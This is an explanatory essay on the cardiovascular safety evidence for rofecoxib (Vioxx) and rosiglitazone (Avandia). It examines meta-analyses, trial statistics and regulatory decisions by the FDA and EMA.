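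The totals for deaths after treatment are also harder to interpret than they appear. *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* reports 17 such deaths in the rofecoxib group and 5 in the placebo group of study 078, and 12 of the 22 came more than 48 weeks after the patient had stopped treatment. Typical follow-up after stopping was longer in the rofecoxib group, at 29 weeks compared with 20. The hazard ratio accounts for this difference in follow-up time, but not for differences between the patients Merck followed and those it lost track of.

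Merck also pointed out that clotting events were equally common in the two groups, affecting 42 patients on rofecoxib and 48 on placebo. But these totals obscured a reversal after 18 months. There were 16 events on rofecoxib and 32 on placebo in the first 18 months, then 26 on rofecoxib and 16 on placebo. A test for whether the ratio changed over time gave a p-value of 0.011. Merck attributed the reversal to chance because its pooled analysis of other trials showed no such pattern.

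Two randomised Alzheimer's trials showed a large excess of deaths among patients taking rofecoxib. This was enough to justify an immediate independent review, even though it did not prove that the drug was killing people through heart attacks.

### Adding up the trials as they arrived

The rest of the evidence was spread over many trials, most with only a few heart attacks each. A **cumulative meta-analysis** combines the results of all available trials and repeats the calculation whenever new results become available. It can detect a harm that no single trial is large enough to show.

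In November 2004 researchers at the University of Berne, working with colleagues in Bristol, published a cumulative meta-analysis of rofecoxib in the *Lancet*. They included 18 randomised trials in people with arthritis or back pain and compared the number of heart attacks on rofecoxib with the number on placebo or another painkiller. Their running total changed abruptly in 2000:

| Trials included | Patients | Heart attacks | p-value |
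|---|---|---|---|
| Before VIGOR | 5,193 | 16 | 0.855 |
| With VIGOR | 13,269 | 40 | 0.070 |
| With trial 090 | 14,247 | 44 | 0.034 |
| All available by the end of 2000 | 20,742 | 52 | 0.010 |

Before VIGOR, the combined trials showed no sign of harm, which supports the view that the FDA did not overlook a pattern in 1999. The combined result then became statistically significant when trial 090 was added, one of the two six-week trials that the FDA's statistician had set aside as too small to assess heart risk. By the end of 2000, the relative risk was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The FDA already held nearly all of these trials and received the rest in 2001. The Berne team took much of its data from the FDA's files.

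The team's analysis doesn't fully support its conclusion that Merck should have withdrawn rofecoxib years earlier. Nearly half of the heart attacks in the 2000 total came from VIGOR, so much of the uncertainty about naproxen also applies to the combined result. Across all the trials, the relative risk was 2.93 against naproxen but 1.04 against placebo, with an interval from 0.34 to 3.12 for the placebo comparison. The team found no significant difference between these ratios, but the placebo trials had too few heart attacks to detect one. It also combined 11 observational studies of naproxen, which suggested that naproxen reduced heart attacks by about 14%, far too little to explain VIGOR. Repeating a significance test after every new trial also raises the chance of eventually getting a significant result by luck above 5%. In 2000 the combined result was a good reason to warn doctors and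 demand a heart trial, but a weaker reason to take rofecoxib off the market.

Merck last updated its pooled analysis in 2003, still using a combined count that included strokes. The relative risk was 1.14 against placebo (0.77 to 1.68), 0.93 against older painkillers other than naproxen, and 1.61 against naproxen. Rofecoxib did not clearly increase strokes in the arthritis trials, so including them diluted any increase in heart attacks. The Berne team also found a relative risk of 3.88 in trials where outside experts had reviewed the heart events, compared with 0.79 in the others. Poorly classified events may have hidden a real difference in the trials without outside review, although VIGOR was among the reviewed trials and could account for much of the contrast.

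Joseph Ross and colleagues avoided the naproxen problem by using only trials against placebo. Their 2009 analysis in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* drew on individual patient data from 30 trials, which they had obtained through the lawsuits. They counted deaths from any cause together with clotting events:

| Data available by | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
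| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

The evidence therefore reached the threshold in June 2001 and was clearly past it by April 2002, when the FDA approved a label describing the significance of the heart data as unknown. The choice of outcome again mattered, because Ross and colleagues counted all deaths and so captured the excess in the Alzheimer's trials, which Merck's count of vascular events mostly left out. Counting all deaths made the analysis more sensitive, but it also included deaths from accidents and infections.

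MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* describes a study which found that 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, the polyp trial, were in trials that Merck had not published. The FDA could still have seen those trials. In July 2001 it had received a count of deaths from the two main Alzheimer's trials, though not the intention-to-treat analysis. Merck said that the study used flawed methods, and every author had worked as a consultant for people suing the company.

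### APPROVe and the 18-month claim

APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx) tested whether 25 mg of rofecoxib a day could stop bowel polyps from returning. It enrolled 2,586 people for a planned three years of treatment. In September 2004, interim results showed that 3.5% of the rofecoxib group had suffered a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of the placebo group. Because the comparison was with placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September.

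Merck planned to combine heart events from its polyp and cancer trials, which were to include more than 25,000 people. APPROVe, the colon polyp trial in which the danger came to light, was part of that plan, so Topol was partly unfair to write in *Failing the Public Health* that the danger was found only "by happenstance". But one of the cancer trials did not start until 2003, and the board that was to monitor the combined results never met.

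When it withdrew the drug, Merck said the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. The main paper on APPROVe repeated this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2005. The claim suggested that anyone who had taken the drug for less time had been safe.

The claim that the risk began after 18 months depended on a test of whether the hazard ratio changed during the trial. The test can measure time in ordinary months or on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to differences in the early months. The paper described the logarithmic test, but its reported p-value of 0.01 came from the test in ordinary months. The logarithmic test gave 0.07, which was not significant. The journal published a correction in 2006 and removed the 18-month claim. *Vioxx*, from the public guide to medical evidence Testing Treatments, attributes the original claim to a flawed analysis.

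Even a correct p-value of 0.01 would have been evidence only that the ratio changed, not that it was 1 before a particular date, so it would not have shown that the first 18 months were safe. Few events occurred early in the trial, so the data could not rule out a substantial early increase in risk. The first analysis also left out events that happened more than 14 days after a patient stopped treatment.

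Researchers later followed up most of those patients. In the final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, 59 people in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group had a heart attack or stroke or died of vascular causes. The hazard ratio was 1.79 (confidence interval 1.17 to 2.73) and did not change substantially over time. The data were compatible with a risk that rose early and lasted for a year after treatment ended.

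Merck treated two similar patterns differently. In the Alzheimer's trials, the rise after 18 months had a p-value of 0.011, and Merck called it chance. Merck then used a nearly identical p-value in APPROVe as the basis for telling patients when the danger began.

### How many people were harmed

Nobody counted the victims directly, because a heart attack caused by rofecoxib looks like any other. Researchers estimate the total by multiplying three quantities:

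extra events = years of treatment × normal yearly rate of events × (relative risk − 1)

The estimated number of heart attacks caused by rofecoxib can change several times over depending on the normal rate alone. In the arthritis trials, people not taking rofecoxib had about 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years. The rate was 11.6 among rofecoxib users in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, many of whom already had heart disease. If rofecoxib multiplied the risk by 2.24, as the Berne team found, a year of treatment would cause one extra heart attack for every 556 people like those in the trials, but one for every 70 people like those in Tennessee.

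Published estimates of the drug's harm therefore vary widely. Berman cites a November 2004 news report that an FDA study had linked the drug to 27,785 heart attacks and deaths. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied relative risks to national prescription figures and an assumed normal rate of the disease.

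*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) mentions a much larger figure, a potential 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. Multiplying the 80 million people who took rofecoxib by the 16 extra events per 1,000 people in APPROVe gives about this number. That calculation assumes everyone had as much treatment as the participants in APPROVe, which was planned to last three years. Many people take painkillers for only a few weeks, so the figure is probably far too high, even though ordinary patients had more heart disease than people in the trial.

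All these totals also depend on what patients would have taken instead of rofecoxib. In their 2005 memorandum for the FDA, Jenkins and Seligman concluded that long trials had not clearly shown rofecoxib and similar drugs to be more dangerous to the heart than older NSAIDs. Most of the older drugs had never been tested against placebo in long trials, so this conclusion reflected missing evidence as much as evidence of equal risk. A patient who switched from rofecoxib to a drug such as diclofenac might still have had some of the added heart risk, and would have had a higher risk of a bleeding ulcer. An estimate of harm compared with placebo therefore probably overstates how many heart attacks an earlier withdrawal would have prevented.

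### New powers and health records

In September 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which let the FDA order label changes and require companies to run safety studies after approval when evidence of a serious risk emerged. With these powers, the FDA could have demanded a heart trial in 2000 and would not have had to bargain with Merck over the warning's wording. The act also required companies to register most trials and publish their results, so an abandoned trial like study 126 would now be harder to hide. It did not require every large trial to have a safety monitoring board, which study 078 had needed most.

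Congress also told the FDA to look for harm in routine health records instead of waiting for doctors to report it. Doctors report fewer than one in ten serious side effects, according to an estimate cited by Moslemzadeh and colleagues. Doctors also rarely suspect a drug when an elderly patient has a heart attack. To comply, the FDA built the Sentinel system, in which insurers and health organisations keep their own records, run the FDA's queries on them and return mainly summary results. The law set a target of covering 100 million people by 2012.

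Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested how soon this kind of search could have detected rofecoxib's effect. They used British general practice records from 1999 to 2004 and found 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. One analysis compared these patients with similar users without such an event. People prescribed the drug in the previous three months had 18% more events than people who had stopped more than six months earlier. The risk was already higher among those who had taken the drug continuously for three to six months, which is further evidence against the 18-month claim. This method would have produced a significant result three years after the drug went on sale.

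Their other method compared each patient's prescriptions just before the event with their earlier ones. It gave a significant risk ratio of 3.94 after two years, but this fell to 1.83 when they used all five years. The early figure was probably inflated because prescribing of a new drug usually grows, so patients are more likely to be taking it recently than earlier, whether or not it harms them. The researchers adjusted for age but not for this trend. They also knew which drug and which harm to look for, while a regulator has to search many combinations of drugs and harms and deal with the false alarms.

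In May 2001, two years after launch, the health records would have provided evidence that did not depend on a comparison with naproxen. This would not have been the first warning, since the VIGOR results had come more than a year earlier. But the FDA's advisers had said in February 2001 that VIGOR alone could not settle the question, and Merck did not withdraw the drug until more than three years after May 2001.

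## Rosiglitazone: a drug approved on blood sugar and a disputed risk to the heart

In May 2007, less than three years after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, another widely prescribed drug came under suspicion of causing heart attacks. Rosiglitazone (Avandia) is a pill for type 2 diabetes, the most common form of the disease. In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, developed the drug. The FDA approved it in 1999, and European regulators followed in 2000. Annual sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006.

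Researchers broadly agree that rosiglitazone can cause heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body. They still disagree about whether it also causes heart attacks, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle. Regulators therefore had to decide how to respond without knowing whether the drug caused heart attacks.

### Approval on a surrogate endpoint

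Regulators approved rosiglitazone because it improved a surrogate endpoint called HbA1c, which is the share of a patient's haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it. The red blood cells that contain haemoglobin live for about four months, so HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months.

In *Rosiglitazone* (2010), Blind, Dunder and colleagues, European regulators writing in a personal capacity, defend HbA1c as a basis for approval. High blood sugar causes symptoms, so lowering it helps patients directly. Lower HbA1c is also associated with less damage to the small blood vessels of the eyes, kidneys and nerves. GlaxoSmithKline's *Cardiovascular Safety of Rosiglitazone* (2007), a briefing document for FDA advisers, cites research in which a one-point fall in HbA1c was associated with a 37% lower risk of this damage.

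The argument is much weaker for the large blood vessels. Blind and colleagues acknowledge that there was little clear evidence that any diabetes drug prevented heart attacks or strokes. Heart disease and stroke account for 65% of deaths among people with diabetes, according to figures in the same GSK document. A fall in HbA1c was therefore poor evidence about the most lethal complications of diabetes, although it was good evidence about some others.

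Rosiglitazone also does more than lower blood sugar, because it activates PPARγ, a receptor in the cell nucleus that switches on many genes. In *Rosiglitazone*, a *BMJ* investigation (Cohen, 2010), Edwin Gale, a diabetologist who advised European regulators, said that this new mechanism accounted for the drug's side effects and should have made regulators more cautious. At the time, many diabetologists were excited by it.

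### What reviewers knew in 1999 and 2000

SmithKline Beecham applied to the FDA for approval of rosiglitazone in November 1998, with data that included more than 2,000 patients treated for at least a year. The FDA's *Medical Officer's Review of New Drug Application* (Misbin, 1999) covered heart abnormalities, swelling from retained fluid, body weight and blood fats in separate parts of its safety review. The agency's advisers agreed unanimously in April 1999 that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the FDA approved the drug in May. Patients could take it as their first diabetes drug. The label mentioned swelling and said the drug was not for people with advanced heart failure.

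The FDA was also under pressure to find a replacement for troglitazone, an earlier drug of the same class that damaged the liver. Cohen reports that this pressure encouraged a fast review.

European reviewers had similar data, but in October 1999 a majority of the committee that advises the European Medicines Agency (EMA) voted against approval, mainly because they were uncertain about the drug's effects on the heart. The reviewers knew the drug caused fluid retention, weight gain and anaemia, and that it had a potentially unfavourable effect on blood fats. Patients who took it with insulin had more heart failure than patients on insulin alone. Blind and colleagues report no apparent increase in heart attacks or strokes, although the review article *Thiazolidinediones* reports that in several early trials, patients on rosiglitazone had more cardiovascular events than patients on placebo.

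The company appealed. The EMA appointed new lead assessors and convened an expert panel in February 2000, and the committee recommended approval the following month. Silvio Garattini, who sat on the committee, told Cohen that it had reversed its decision without any new evidence. But the committee approved a narrower use than the company had first requested. Doctors could prescribe rosiglitazone only to patients for whom an older drug had failed or was unsuitable, and never to patients who had heart failure or were taking insulin.

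The EMA also required two studies. It was satisfied with the drug's short-term safety but considered the long-term data limited, according to EMA's *Assessment report for AVAGLIM*, a later review of a combination pill. One study would examine the hearts of patients who already had heart failure. The other, RECORD, would follow several thousand patients for years and count deaths and hospital admissions from cardiovascular causes. Garattini says regulators often compromise this way when they cannot agree on a drug's dangers. The drawback is that patients take the drug before the studies are finished, and RECORD's full results did not arrive until 2009.

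In 2001 the FDA refused to approve rosiglitazone for use with insulin. *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA. What should we learn?* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012) reports that the agency's reviewers thought the small improvement in surrogate endpoints, such as blood sugar, did not justify the added risk of heart failure and other heart problems. They wanted trials longer than 26 weeks that showed less illness and death. The FDA approved the combination in 2003, though no such trials existed.

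### GSK's pooled analysis

In January 2004 the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala said it was receiving an unusually high number of reports of heart problems in people taking rosiglitazone or pioglitazone (Actos), a rival drug in the same class. The following year GSK combined the patient records from its own trials to look for heart failure and events caused by poor blood supply to the heart, such as angina and heart attacks.

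The final analysis covered 42 trials, all but four of which lasted six months or less. Events caused by poor blood supply to the heart occurred in 171 of the 8,604 patients on rosiglitazone (1.99%) and 85 of the 5,633 on placebo or other treatments (1.51%). The hazard ratio was 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.70). GSK sent preliminary results to the FDA in October 2005 and the final ones on 4 August 2006.

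FDA scientists objected to GSK's method. The company had grouped patients by the treatment they took and had not kept each trial's comparison separate. An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong:

| Invented trial | Heart attacks on the drug | Heart attacks in the control group | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: older patients, long trial | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 1.5 |
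| B: healthier patients, short trial | 9 of 3,000 (0.3%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 1.5 |
| Both trials added together | 39 of 4,000 (0.98%) | 42 of 3,000 (1.4%) | 0.70 |

The drug raises the risk by half in each trial, but the combined totals make it look protective because most of the people taking it are in the low-risk trial. A sound meta-analysis compares patients within each trial before averaging the results. The FDA therefore began its own analysis of GSK's data, which eventually gave a result similar to the company's, so the flaw in the company's method had not created the signal.

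GSK had also sent the FDA a study of insurance records for 33,363 patients, in which the rate of hospital treatment for heart attacks and blocked heart arteries was almost the same on rosiglitazone as on other drugs, with a hazard ratio of 0.93 (0.80 to 1.10). Andrew von Eschenbach, the FDA's commissioner, told Congress in June 2007 that the agency had not discussed either study publicly because the two contradicted each other and it was still reanalysing the data. He also feared that frightened patients would stop treatment and lose control of their blood sugar.

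European regulators had the same two studies, and in September 2006 they added both the hazard ratio of 1.31 and the reassuring result from the insurance records to the European product information. American doctors got no such notice until 21 May 2007, nine and a half months after the FDA received the final analysis and 19 months after it received the preliminary one. The FDA's caution about the statistics was reasonable, but a regulator could publish conflicting evidence without first resolving the conflict, as the European regulators did.

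GSK's role in the delay was mixed. It proposed adding both studies to the American label when it submitted them, and the FDA had still not decided on the proposal in July 2007. However, GSK did not use the faster procedure it had used for five earlier safety changes to the label. In 2012 GSK also pleaded guilty in a US court to failing to report certain safety data on rosiglitazone to the FDA.

A US Senate committee had already accused GSK in February 2010 of knowing about the possible danger long before the public did. According to *Rosiglitazone and cardiovascular disease revisited* (Davis and Prins, 2010), the committee's report concluded that executives had tried to intimidate doctors who spoke about the risk and to play down unfavourable findings. GSK rejected its conclusions and pointed out that the FDA had considered the evidence in 2007 and kept the drug on the market.

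### The 2007 meta-analysis

American doctors learned the news from an outside analysis. Steven Nissen, a Cleveland Clinic researcher who had helped reanalyse rofecoxib's VIGOR trial in 2001, and the statistician Kathy Wolski analysed trial summaries that GSK had posted on its website. GSK had agreed to post trial results to settle a New York State lawsuit over a different drug, the antidepressant paroxetine.

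Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, selected 42 of 116 trials. Each of the 42 had a randomised control group, lasted more than 24 weeks and reported at least one heart attack or cardiovascular death. Nissen and Wolski calculated **odds ratios**. The odds of a heart attack are the number of people who have one divided by the number who do not. When an event is rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the relative risk.

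| Outcome | Rosiglitazone | Control | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) | 0.03 |
| Death from cardiovascular causes | 39 | 22 | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) | 0.06 |

Heart attacks were thus 43% more common on rosiglitazone, and cardiovascular deaths 64% more common. The second result fell just short of statistical significance.

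The odds ratio of 1.43 is fairer than the simple totals because it compares patients within each trial. In the totals, heart attacks were slightly less common on rosiglitazone, affecting 0.55% of all patients on the drug and 0.59% of all controls. Some critics quoted these percentages against the paper, but they come from adding unequal trials together, the same mistake as in the last row of the invented example.

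Nissen and Wolski acknowledged the weaknesses of their data. They had no records of individual patients, so they could not tell when an event occurred or whether one person had several. The trials had tested the drug's effect on blood sugar, and in most of them no expert panel had checked the reported heart attacks. The result was based on 158 heart attacks, and it would not have been statistically significant if a few of those in the rosiglitazone group had occurred in the control group instead.

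### Why rare events make the answer depend on the method

Most of the trials had very few heart attacks, and many had none. The usual formulas do not work properly for such trials, and statisticians have several ways to adjust them.

Suppose that 200 people take a drug and 100 take a placebo. One person on the drug has a heart attack and nobody on placebo does. The odds on placebo are then zero, and dividing by zero gives no usable odds ratio. A common repair adds 0.5 to every count, including the counts of people who stayed well:

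(1.5 ÷ 199.5) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 100.5) = 1.5

Another repair adds a larger amount to the larger group, in proportion to its size. Nissen and Wolski used the **Peto method**, which needs no additions. It compares the number of events on the drug with the number expected if the drug had no effect. The table shows what each method gives for this trial, and for an otherwise identical trial in which nobody has a heart attack:

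| Method | One heart attack, on the drug | No heart attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Peto | 4.5 | No result; trial left out |
| Add 0.5 to every count | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Add amounts in proportion to group size | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The same single heart attack can produce an estimated increase in the odds of anywhere from 50% to 350%. When a trial has no heart attacks, adding 0.5 to every count makes the drug appear to halve the risk, only because more people took the drug than the placebo. Each small trial has little weight in the combined average, but the rosiglitazone analysis included dozens of them.

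Analysts also disagree about whether to include trials without events in the average. Such a trial provides no information about the ratio of the two risks, but it does provide information about the absolute difference between them, since it shows that both were low.

In *Rosiglitazone*, Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) tested how much these choices mattered. They found 12 more trials on GSK's website that had no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, which brought the total to 54 trials and 30,242 patients. When they included all 54 and calculated the absolute difference in risk, the increase in heart attacks was no longer significant (p = 0.06), nor was the increase in cardiovascular deaths (p = 0.16).

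The drug looked more dangerous when Friedrich and colleagues kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference between the groups. Some of the original trials had compared it with another active drug, such as metformin, which may itself protect the heart. In the remaining comparisons, the increases in both heart attacks (p = 0.01) and cardiovascular deaths (p = 0.03) were statistically significant. They estimated one extra heart attack for every 476 people treated, with a confidence interval from 244 to 10,000.

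Other critics focused on the Peto method. *The Blow Up*, a review of the controversy, describes a reanalysis by Diamond and colleagues, who tried six alternative methods and concluded that it was unclear whether the drug raised or lowered the risk. The Peto method can mislead when groups are unequal in size. But Friedrich and colleagues note that the standard alternatives tend to hide real effects when events are rare, and methods less prone to this error gave results close to Nissen and Wolski's. Almost all their estimates suggested some increase in heart attacks, and the dispute was mainly about whether chance could explain it.

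### The decisions of 2007

The FDA issued a safety alert on the day the meta-analysis appeared. On 30 July its advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart problems caused by poor blood supply, and then 22 to 1 that it should stay on the market.

FDA staff disagreed about whether to withdraw rosiglitazone. According to Pouwels and van Grootheest, the office that monitors drugs after approval wanted to withdraw it. That office accepted that there was no definitive proof of harm but argued that the danger was serious enough to act on despite the uncertainty. The office that approves new drugs thought the evidence too weak for withdrawal and recommended stronger warnings and a new trial. Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, sided with the approval office. In November the agency added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about the possible risk of heart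 attacks. Europe added warnings in January 2008.

Both regulators had noticed the signal. They kept the drug on sale partly because they expected better evidence from RECORD, which was still running.

### What RECORD could and could not show

RECORD began in April 2001 and enrolled 4,447 people whose diabetes was no longer controlled by metformin or a sulfonylurea, the two standard kinds of pill. One group added rosiglitazone to the pill they were already taking, while the other took metformin and a sulfonylurea together. It was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether any increase in the hazard of cardiovascular death or hospital admission with rosiglitazone was less than 20% (a hazard ratio below 1.20).

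The trial was open label, meaning patients and their doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. This knowledge may make a doctor quicker or slower to send a patient with chest pain to hospital. An expert panel judged the events without knowing the treatment, but it could judge only the cases it received.

The patients also had far fewer events than the planners had expected, about 2.5% a year instead of 11%. The final results, from Cohen, *The Blow Up* and GSK's *Large long term study shows Avandia has no increased overall cardiovascular risk*, were these:

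| Outcome | Rosiglitazone (2,220) | Control (2,227) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death or hospital admission | 321 | 323 | 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) |
| Cardiovascular death | 60 | 71 | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.18) |
| Heart attack | 64 | 56 | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) |
| Stroke | 46 | 63 | 0.72 (0.49 to 1.06) |

RECORD met its target, since 1.16 is below 1.20. But its main outcome combined heart attacks with many other reasons for entering hospital, including strokes and amputations, and this could mask an increase in heart attacks. For heart attacks alone, the results were compatible with anything from a 20% decrease to a 63% increase. Nissen and Wolski's estimate of a 43% increase falls inside that range, so the trial did not refute it.

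Heart failure was the exception. An interim analysis in 2007 had already shown about twice as many hospital admissions for heart failure in the rosiglitazone group as in the comparison group (47 vs. 22).

Differences in care may have hidden some harm. By the end of the trial, 55% of patients on rosiglitazone were taking statins, drugs that help prevent heart attacks, compared with 46% of controls. Researchers also lost track of some patients. According to the EMA, the trial lacked data on cardiovascular events for 7.2% of the patient-years it should have covered, but lacked data on deaths for only 2.0%.

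### Thomas Marciniak and the case records

In October 2009 the FDA asked Thomas Marciniak, a medical officer in its heart-drug division, to review RECORD's cardiovascular events. He concluded that the FDA would have rejected the trial's design if it had seen the plan in advance. The agency had not seen it because the trial took place outside the United States at the request of European regulators.

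Marciniak then read the case report forms of 549 patients, including one file of 1,438 pages. He reported 70 serious problems, including events that the expert panel never received and gaps in the information on patients who had stopped treatment. About four out of five problems favoured rosiglitazone. In eight cases, all in patients taking rosiglitazone, the investigators had failed to refer a possible event to the panel.

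He calculated that if the trial had missed just 15 heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group, adding them would raise the relative risk to about 1.4 and make it statistically significant. The European regulators had not looked for such errors. Bo Odlind, who had led their original assessment, told Cohen that the EMA works from the company's summaries and asks for more only if it sees a need.

Marciniak's review had its own flaws. Only 100 of the 549 files were a random sample, and the rest came from patients whose events had been in dispute, so his error rate could not be applied to the whole trial. Other FDA reviewers later objected that he had hidden the treatment information himself before judging the files, so he was not truly blinded. GSK replied that an FDA inspection had found no widespread problems that would make the data unreliable. Marciniak had good reason to doubt the count of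 heart attacks, but he had not established the correct count.

### 2010: two regulators, two decisions

An FDA committee of 33 advisers met in July 2010. Twelve voted to withdraw rosiglitazone, ten to restrict it severely and seven to add warnings. Three wanted no change, and one abstained. In September the FDA restricted the drug so tightly that few doctors would prescribe it, and on the same day the EMA recommended suspending it in Europe.

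The evidence of harm had not become much stronger since 2007. Pouwels and van Grootheest argue that an increase in deaths looked even less likely than before. But regulators could no longer wait, because RECORD had ended without settling the question and the FDA had halted a new safety trial, TIDE.

The EMA also had practical reasons for recommending suspension. A study of British general practice records suggested that about 8% of patients on rosiglitazone had a heart condition listed on the label as a reason not to take it, so the warnings were not working well. The EMA's advisers could not identify any group of patients who would do better on rosiglitazone than on pioglitazone. Blind and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence of a risk was sometimes conflicting, but say that it "ultimately could not be refuted". The committee had approved the drug in 2000 despite doubts about its safety,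 and recommended suspending it in 2010 because those doubts remained, which in effect reversed the burden of proof.

### The Duke re-adjudication

The FDA let rosiglitazone stay on the American market on condition that GSK pay for an independent review of the deaths, heart attacks and strokes in the RECORD trial. The Duke Clinical Research Institute, a university centre that runs and assesses trials, judged them again. Husten (2013) writes in *Report on the RECORD Trial Released* that the new results agreed with the original ones. The rosiglitazone group had slightly more heart attacks and fewer strokes, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

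FDA officials said at a public meeting in June 2013 that the agency lacked the information, process and resources to re-adjudicate trial data itself, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Trial Re-Adjudication Beyond FDA's Abilities, Agency Officials Say*. Robert Temple, a senior official, said the FDA held only part of the material it would have needed. Besides the case report forms, checking a diagnosis may require hospital notes, test results and death certificates. Marciniak was able to find problems in the RECORD files the agency held, but it would have needed more records to correct the result.

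Nissen objected that the Duke review was not independent either, because GSK had supplied the files and was facing lawsuits over the drug. FDA reviewers were more impressed. CardioExchange's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013) quotes one who found the review of deaths comprehensive but thought RECORD's design "irreparably hampers" any firm conclusion about the heart. The Duke review is most convincing on deaths, which are hard to overlook and can be counted whether or not a doctor admitted the patient. It is less convincing on heart attacks, because the Duke experts could not judge any that nobody had recorded.

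At that meeting, 13 of 26 advisers voted to loosen the restrictions, seven to remove them, five to keep them unchanged, and one to withdraw the drug. Nissen had accused the FDA of choosing a friendlier committee. CardioExchange found that most of the 2010 advisers who did not return had voted to restrict or withdraw rosiglitazone. But so had two-thirds of the whole 2010 committee, which makes the finding weak evidence of bias.

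The FDA lifted its restrictions later in 2013, when hardly anyone was still taking rosiglitazone. American prescriptions had fallen from 5.1 million in 2008 to about 12,600 in 2012. In Europe the company did not apply to renew its suspended authorisation, which expired in July 2015, according to the EMA.

### The 2020 reanalysis of patient records

GSK later let outside researchers analyse individual patient records from its trials. For *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020), Wallach, Wang and colleagues obtained records from 33 suitable trials with 21,156 patients, and summary results from more than 100 other trials. Their main analyses left out RECORD because it included a period of observation after treatment.

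| Outcome | Trials with patient records: odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | With summaries of other trials added |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, heart failure or death | 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61) | Not calculated |
| Heart failure | 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) | Not calculated |
| Heart attack | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) |
| Cardiovascular death | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.41) | 1.12 (0.72 to 1.74) |

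The combined outcome was clearly more common on rosiglitazone, but heart failure probably accounted for much of the increase. The estimated increase in heart attacks was far below Nissen and Wolski's 43% and could have been due to chance. Adding RECORD reduced the odds ratio for the combined outcome to 1.17, which was still statistically significant. When the researchers included every trial, even those without events, the odds ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.

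The patient records also showed errors in the GSK summaries that earlier analysts had relied on. Wallach and colleagues could compare the two sources for 29 trials. The patient records showed more heart attacks than the summaries in 26 of those trials, and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five.

Even these records were incomplete. After Marciniak criticised the paper, Wallach, Krumholz and Ross admitted in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data* (2021) that they had undercounted deaths in four trials. GSK had supplied no separate file of deaths for three of these trials. The researchers believed the file for the fourth, a large trial called ADOPT, was incomplete. They could not rerun the analysis because their access to the data had ended around the time they submitted the paper. The sources were also confusing. One company summary of ADOPT listed 48 deaths,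 counting only those during treatment or within 30 days of the last dose, while the full report listed 96.

The researchers said their overall conclusions still held. That is plausible for heart failure, but it leaves their estimates for deaths in doubt.

### A real harm found late, or an overreaction?

Those who believe regulators acted too slowly can point to evidence that consistently suggested a risk to the heart. GSK, the FDA, and Nissen and Wolski all found more heart problems on rosiglitazone when they combined the short trials. Nissen and Wolski's 2010 update, with 56 trials including RECORD, still showed a statistically significant 28% increase in heart attacks. In DREAM, a trial of about 5,300 people at risk of diabetes, events caused by poor blood supply were about 30% more common on rosiglitazone, though chance could explain the difference. The drug's effects on fluid and blood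 fats could plausibly explain a higher risk to the heart.

Comparisons with pioglitazone strengthened this case. In 2010 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues studied 227,571 older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. People taking rosiglitazone had 18% more heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and deaths combined than people taking pioglitazone, or one extra event for every 60 people treated for a year. Nobody had shown that rosiglitazone prevented heart attacks or saved lives, and pioglitazone lowered blood sugar in much the same way. On this view, regulators could act without proof of harm, because patients had little to lose by switching.

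Sceptics can reply that the apparent risk shrank as data accumulated. When GSK added ten more trials to its pooled analysis, the hazard ratio fell from 1.31 to about 1.10 and was no longer statistically significant. In ADOPT, which followed 4,351 patients for a median of four years, the hazard ratio was 0.96 against metformin and 1.16 against glyburide, a sulfonylurea, both with wide confidence intervals. Neither RECORD nor the later meta-analyses showed a clear increase in cardiovascular deaths.

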